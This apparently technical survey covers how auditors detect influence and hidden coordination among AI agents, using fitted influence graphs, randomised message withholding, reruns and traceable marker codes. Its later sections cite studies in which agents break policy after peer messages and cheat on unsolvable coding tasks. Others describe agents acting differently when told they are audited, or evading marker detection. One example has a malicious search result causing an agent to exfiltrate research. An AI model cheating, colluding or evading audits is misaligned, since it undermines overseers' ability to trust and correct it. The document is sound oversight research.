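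The upper limit on A's rate of prompting D must allow for masking. Suppose A acted in 300 episodes, each of which continued for ten minutes after A's action. D acted in 30 of them, on average five minutes after A, but a planner had also acted before D every time. The fit might attribute all 30 actions to the planner and estimate A's rate as zero. A cautious limit should be calculated as if A had prompted all 30. With 2,850 minutes spent waiting for D to act, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.014 per minute, which is a 13 per cent chance of prompting D within ten minutes. If D had never acted after A, the limit would have been a chance of about 1 per cent.

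This cautious upper limit holds even if a hidden cause prompted some of D's actions, because the calculation already attributes those actions to A. Such a cause can, however, make a reported arrow wrong. The limit can be too low if something restrained D while A was active, or if the delays are not exponential.

Limits that hold for all pairs at once must be wider. For all 999,000 pairs, the limit when D never responds rises from about 3 divided by the pair's total waiting time to about 16.8 divided by that time. With 3,000 minutes of waiting per pair, the auditor could rule out influences that prompt a response within ten minutes in more than about 5 per cent of episodes. Restoring the one-in-a-hundred limit would take 5.6 times as much waiting for every pair.

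### What the graph supports for each audit statement

| Statement | Most that a fitted graph can support | Example of defensible wording |
|---|---|---|
| A influences B | a conditional finding | "If the log includes every common cause and the delay model is right, A prompts B to open this file." |
| A does not influence B | a conditional finding, stated as an upper limit | "In the logged conditions, A prompted B to open this file in fewer than one episode in a hundred." |
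| A is the coordinator | a ranking of leads | "A has the most outgoing arrows, so we read its messages first." |
| Nobody outside the approved channels is coordinating | nothing | – |

To report that "A influences B", the auditor should support the condition with evidence from outside the graph, such as a complete record of schedules and feeds. Without it, the arrow is only a lead. The arrow should also survive stability selection or a procedure that limits false discoveries, because otherwise it may be one of the thousands that appear by chance.

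An upper limit on A's influence on B for one action over one period is not enough to support the finding "A does not influence B", because A might affect B with a message it has not yet sent. The limit can still help someone decide whether A caused a past series of incidents.

Stability selection helps support the finding "A is the coordinator". If it leaves at most 200 false arrows among 1,000 agents, the average is at most 0.2 per agent, so random error is unlikely to explain an agent with 20 outgoing arrows. But the agent might be a fast monitor, or the one that the scheduler wakes first, rather than a coordinator. Reading its messages could quickly show which it is.

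At any confidence level, an estimated graph cannot support a finding that no agents are coordinating, because it has no information about agents missing from the log, actions that the auditor did not count as events, or influence on what agents write. If every pair of agents has a useful upper limit on influence, the auditor can report those limits instead.

### Whether an auditor should use these graphs

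The best argument for these graphs is that they save human attention, which is scarce. In the example of 1,000 agents, an auditor who examined pairs at random would need to check about 33,300 to find 100 real influences. Working through the reported arrows would take about 470 checks, even though 79 per cent of those arrows are false. Computing time is less scarce than attention, and by Meinshausen and Bühlmann's estimates, fitting 100 half-logs takes only about 25 to 50 times as long as fitting the full log once.

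A false arrow can still be a useful lead. On Moltbook, a graph estimated from comment times would probably have connected the four accounts that Li attributes to a single operator. Those accounts may never have influenced each other, but the arrows between them might have led an auditor to the operator.

The most serious objection is that people may blame an agent, or the firm that runs it, because of assumptions that nobody can check. A firm whose agent appears to prompt another cannot use the log to prove that a hidden scheduler was responsible, because both explanations may fit the log equally well. The record that would clear the firm may belong to someone else. Agents that respond quickly to everyone also tend to look influential, so a firm that supplies monitoring agents would attract more false accusations than one that supplies slow specialists.

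The false discovery rate describes the whole list of arrows, so a low rate does not protect an individual firm from false findings. If five arrows in a list of 100 are false and ten of the 100 start at one firm's agents, all five false arrows could be among those ten. An auditor who reports only the arrows involving that firm therefore cannot apply the 5 per cent rate to them.

This objection is decisive when an arrow is the only evidence. It matters much less when someone will read the messages before anyone is blamed, because most false arrows then lead only to unnecessary reading. An auditor can reasonably use a fitted graph to decide whose messages to request, but should not name a firm in a finding until messages, provenance records or an experiment support the arrow.

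## Probing the agents instead of only watching them

An auditor who can act on the system can test an estimated arrow by experiment. A probe is a deliberate change to the system, such as starting an episode at a chosen agent or withholding a message. Some probes make the fitted graph more reliable, and others test a single arrow without requiring a fitted graph.

### Choosing where episodes start

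In the four-agent pipeline, the incoherence margin ε for agent 3 is the share of the relevant episodes that agent 2 starts. An auditor could raise that share from 1 per cent to one third by handing tasks directly to agents 0, 1 and 2 equally often. The factor ((2 − ε)/ε)⁴ in the bound on the number of episodes needed would then fall from about 1.6 billion to 625. The number actually needed would probably fall by much less, because the bound is very pessimistic.

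This doesn't work everywhere. In the star, the margin depends on the workers' rates, and an episode that starts at a worker goes no further. Daneshmand and colleagues leave open whether every network has a distribution of starting agents and an observation window that satisfy the condition, and whether there is an efficient way to find them. The best distribution also depends on the graph the auditor is trying to find, so spreading the starts evenly is a sensible default.

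Choosing which agents start an episode can help even when the incoherence condition still fails. In the example with two planners, the fit drew a false arrow from a fast monitor to worker D at every positive penalty. Suppose the auditor makes the monitor act alone in 1 per cent of episodes and watches for ten minutes each time, during which D does nothing. With unlimited data and a penalty of 0.1, the fit drops the false arrow, and the fitted rate from each planner to D rises from 0.50 to 0.83. D's ten minutes of silence count as evidence against the arrow in the fit, but they don't enter the incoherence condition. The probe has to resemble the monitor's normal output, since D might ignore an empty summary and act on a real one.

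### Withholding messages at random

To test one arrow directly, the auditor can have software flip a coin each time A sends B a message, and deliver or withhold the message accordingly. The auditor then records whether B takes the action under study within, say, ten minutes. The estimate is

effect = share of delivered messages after which B acts − share of withheld messages after which B acts.

An unlogged scheduler may wake both agents, and a shared model may give them the same habits, but neither can affect the coin flip that decides whether the message arrives. The two groups therefore have, on average, the same mix of schedules, tasks and habits, and differ systematically only in whether the message arrived. If a scheduler drives both agents and B ignores A, the estimate from the coin flips tends to zero, the correct value, as the data grow, whereas the fitted rate tends to a wrong value.

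For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

messages, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that B acts with and without the message. If A's messages raise B's chance of opening a certain file from 10 to 20 per cent, that is about 200 per group. If they raise it from 1 to 2 per cent, it is about 2,300. Neither number depends on how many other agents there are or on the incoherence condition.

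The calculation treats messages as independent. When A sends several messages about one task, the auditor should use one coin flip to decide whether to withhold all of them, because withholding an early message can change B's response to a later one. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar approach in a Facebook experiment on 253 million people. When Facebook assigned a person and a link to the hidden condition, it hid every friend's post of that link from that person's feed.

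Those who shared a hidden link often did so soon after a friend had, with a median gap of 20 hours, compared with 6 hours for links in the feed. A method based on timing could easily have mistaken some of these shares for influence through the feed. Friends could still have passed links on outside Facebook, so the experiment measures the effect of the feed rather than all influence between friends.

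Delaying messages at random does less damage than withholding them. Suppose B always acts eventually, and its action times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If B waits for A's message, a ten-minute delay should make B act ten minutes later on average, and about 63 episodes per group are enough to detect the shift. The test would miss a message that changes what B does but not when B does it.

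### Experiments on messages between language models

In 2026, several research groups ran experiments of this kind on language-model agents. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) recorded the work of the first agents in a team, then gave the last agent their message, an uninformative placebo in the same format, or no message, keeping everything else the same. Across 960 matched cases with four-agent teams, the last agent broke a policy 21.4 per cent of the time with the real message, 5.0 per cent with the placebo and 1.0 per cent with no message. The real message raised the rate by 20.3 percentage points compared with no message and by 16.4 compared with the placebo.

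These averages combine opposite effects. In a follow-up, when the message recommended acting immediately, 218 of 219 agents broke the policy, compared with 21 when Zhu substituted neutral text. When the message recommended checking a prerequisite first, none of 713 broke it, compared with 39 given neutral text. An auditor who finds that A has no average effect on B should therefore look at different kinds of message separately.

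The placebo matters because receiving any message can change what an agent does. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied agents that send each other internal numerical states instead of text. For one small model solving school mathematics problems, the messages lowered accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point compared with no message, so an experiment that only withheld messages would have found almost no effect. But a message from a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the right message raised accuracy by 5.17.

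Agents also change their minds without hearing from anyone, so Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debating agents with agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. They forced agents to answer just before they wrote any reasoning in a round. When one model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65.4 per cent of the time in debate and 22.3 per cent of the time when it reconsidered alone. Reasoning that an agent writes after reading a message may therefore justify a decision it has already made, which makes transcripts weaker evidence than they appear.

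An agent can also receive a message and not read it. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly. A scripted teammate said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem, or stayed silent. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 98 per cent cheated after the message about cheating, 45 per cent after the message about reporting, and 78 per cent after silence. GPT-5.6 Sol agents always cheated in all three conditions, but none opened the message, so their results don't show whether reading it would have influenced them.

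If only some recipients read a message, the effect of reading it is

effect of delivery / (share who read it when delivered − share who read it when withheld).

If delivering a message has an effect of 4 points and 80 per cent of recipients read it, the estimated effect on those who read it is 4 divided by 0.8, or 5 points. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses the same correction for agents that receive a prompt to influence another agent but do not always try. The correction assumes that delivery has an effect only through reading, and a notice that a message is waiting could violate that assumption.

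### Rerunning a copy

Experiments on a copy of the system avoid disrupting real work. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attributing an agent's behaviour to something in its history should involve restoring the agent to the same state and continuing with only that element changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step of a recorded run and measures how the outcomes shift. The method in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* blocks one link at a time, reruns the team and compares the task scores.

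The auditor must repeat each comparison, because the same input can produce different actions. In a check by Zhu, the chosen action varied across identical reruns in 7.3 per cent of cases. The auditor must also regenerate everything after the change, since, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an altered action changes the history behind later decisions. Deleting a message can create a situation that never occurs in normal operation. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that this can bias estimates of what the message contributed, so replacing the message with a realistic one is often better than deleting it.

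A copy also leaves out anything the auditor didn't know to include. If the real agents used a hidden message board, a copy without it would behave differently.

### Marked content

Harmless marked content can reveal a route that is missing from the log. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use such content to trace an agent to the account that runs it. They place a distinctive code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in text the agent will read, then ask the company hosting the agent's language model to search a short period of its logs for the code.

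An auditor could put a different code in each agent's copy of a document. If A's code appears in B's output, and only A received it, the text must have travelled from A to B somehow. A shared model or scheduler could not plausibly produce the match, because a random eight-character code of letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values. The match is strong evidence that B was exposed to text from A, but B might have copied the code without changing anything else it did.

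The absence of a code is much weaker evidence. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Ghost in the Agent* that agents often paraphrase what they read, which removes exact marks. In one of their examples, a malicious search result makes an agent send its research to an outside address, but what it sends need not contain any of the result's wording. To detect that influence, the auditor has to replace the search result and see whether the agent still sends the research. In another example, an agent stores a document in memory and uses it in a report three days later, so the auditor should keep searching for the code after the episode ends.

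An agent trying to evade detection could also strip out anything that looks like a code. Chocron and colleagues therefore developed marks based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone, that an agent cannot remove without losing information it needs. These marks are harder than codes to attribute to one source with confidence.

### Tracing infections through a whole network

Bals, Döring and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Discovery via Infection Tracing*, ask how many experiments it takes to map a network in which each link works at only one of T time steps. The experimenter knows which nodes are linked but not when each link works. In each experiment, the experimenter infects up to k nodes at chosen times and sees which nodes infect which. An infected node can infect others for δ steps.

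Starting once at each of n nodes at every time step takes nT rounds. A more efficient algorithm follows each infection outwards from the nodes it reaches and needs at most

6m + c × (T/δ, rounded up)

rounds, where m is the number of links and c is the number of groups of links close enough in time to belong to the same chain of infections. The same bound holds if the experimenter sees only infection times, as in a bare action log. There are networks for which any method needs a number of rounds proportional to m, even with many starts per round, and others for which it needs a number proportional to nT/(δk).

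For 40 agents, 60 links, 24 time steps, δ = 2 and five groups, the algorithm needs at most 420 rounds, compared with 960 for the simple method. For 1,200 agents with 6,000 links, the first term of the bound alone is 36,000, more than the simple method's 28,800 rounds. But the bound can overestimate the number of rounds needed. On records of face-to-face contact, that number grew by only about 1.78 per link.

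Two assumptions limit what an auditor can take from this. The first is that infection is certain whenever a link works. If an agent responds only 30 per cent of the time, an auditor needs nine trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one response. The second is that the experimenter knows which pairs have links, which an auditor looking for forbidden channels does not. Bals and colleagues show that without this knowledge, no algorithm can do much better than trying everything.

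Controlling many agents at once takes fewer experiments than controlling them one at a time. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) numbers the agents in binary and, for each digit, controls first all the agents with a 1 there and then all those with a 0. Any two agents A and B differ in some digit, so at least one experiment controls A while leaving B free. For 1,200 agents, 22 such interventions are enough to find who is upstream of whom, though each may need many runs. Finding the direct arrows is harder, and if the method has to allow for hidden causes, the number of interventions can grow in proportion to the number of agents. Taking control of half the agents in a live system would also be drastic.

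### What probes can disrupt or miss

Withholding messages can stop useful work. When Zhu hid the messages in four-agent teams, the share of harmless tasks the teams completed fell from 96.5 to 55.9 per cent. In tasks where the last agent needed information from another agent, safe completion fell from 88.7 to 14.6 per cent. An auditor should not withhold messages that might contain a safety warning, and needs the operator's agreement and a rule for stopping the test early.

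Agents may also respond to the audit itself. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor reviewed the team chat, where agents were not allowed to discuss their tasks. The rate of breaking this rule was 6.3 per cent in those teams and 3.2 per cent in the others. Some agents may have wanted to reach the reviewer, since 12 of the 68 posts addressed "the team lead". Agents that notice missing messages might resend them, switch to another channel or behave more carefully until the probes stop.

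The choice of probe determines which influence the auditor measures. If the auditor withholds A's messages to B, A can still influence B through a shared file or a third agent, so a zero effect applies only to the messages. Pausing A at random covers every route, including ones the auditor doesn't know about, but cannot show whether A influences B directly. It also compares A's normal behaviour with inactivity, and A might have a different effect if it did something new.

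### Confirming fitted arrows with probes

Probing every pair among 1,000 agents would take hundreds of millions of messages, so it makes sense to let the fitted graph choose which pairs to test:

1. Fit the graph to the existing log and choose the pairs to test.
2. For each pair, decide in advance which action to measure, for how long, and how many messages to use.
3. Deliver or withhold messages at random in new episodes. If there is no known channel, pause A at random instead.
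4. Report only the effects that appear in the new data, with a limit on false discoveries across all the pairs tested.

The new data are essential because the fit selects pairs partly for coincidences in the old log, and testing on the same log would count those coincidences again. When Batra and colleagues screened many candidates, they likewise used half of their questions to select candidates and the other half to confirm the selected ones.

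In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, 21 per cent of the reported arrows were real. Suppose the auditor probes 100 of those arrows, chosen at random, with 400 messages each, and every real influence doubles B's chance of acting from 10 to 20 per cent. About 17 of the 21 real arrows should pass, along with about two of the 79 false ones. With about 780 messages per arrow, the auditor could set a threshold strict enough that probably no false arrows would pass.

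The second stage cannot recover arrows that the first missed. In this example, the fit misses 300 real arrows among the about 986,000 pairs it does not report, or roughly one in 3,300. Probing 1,000 of those pairs at random would probably find none of the missed arrows.
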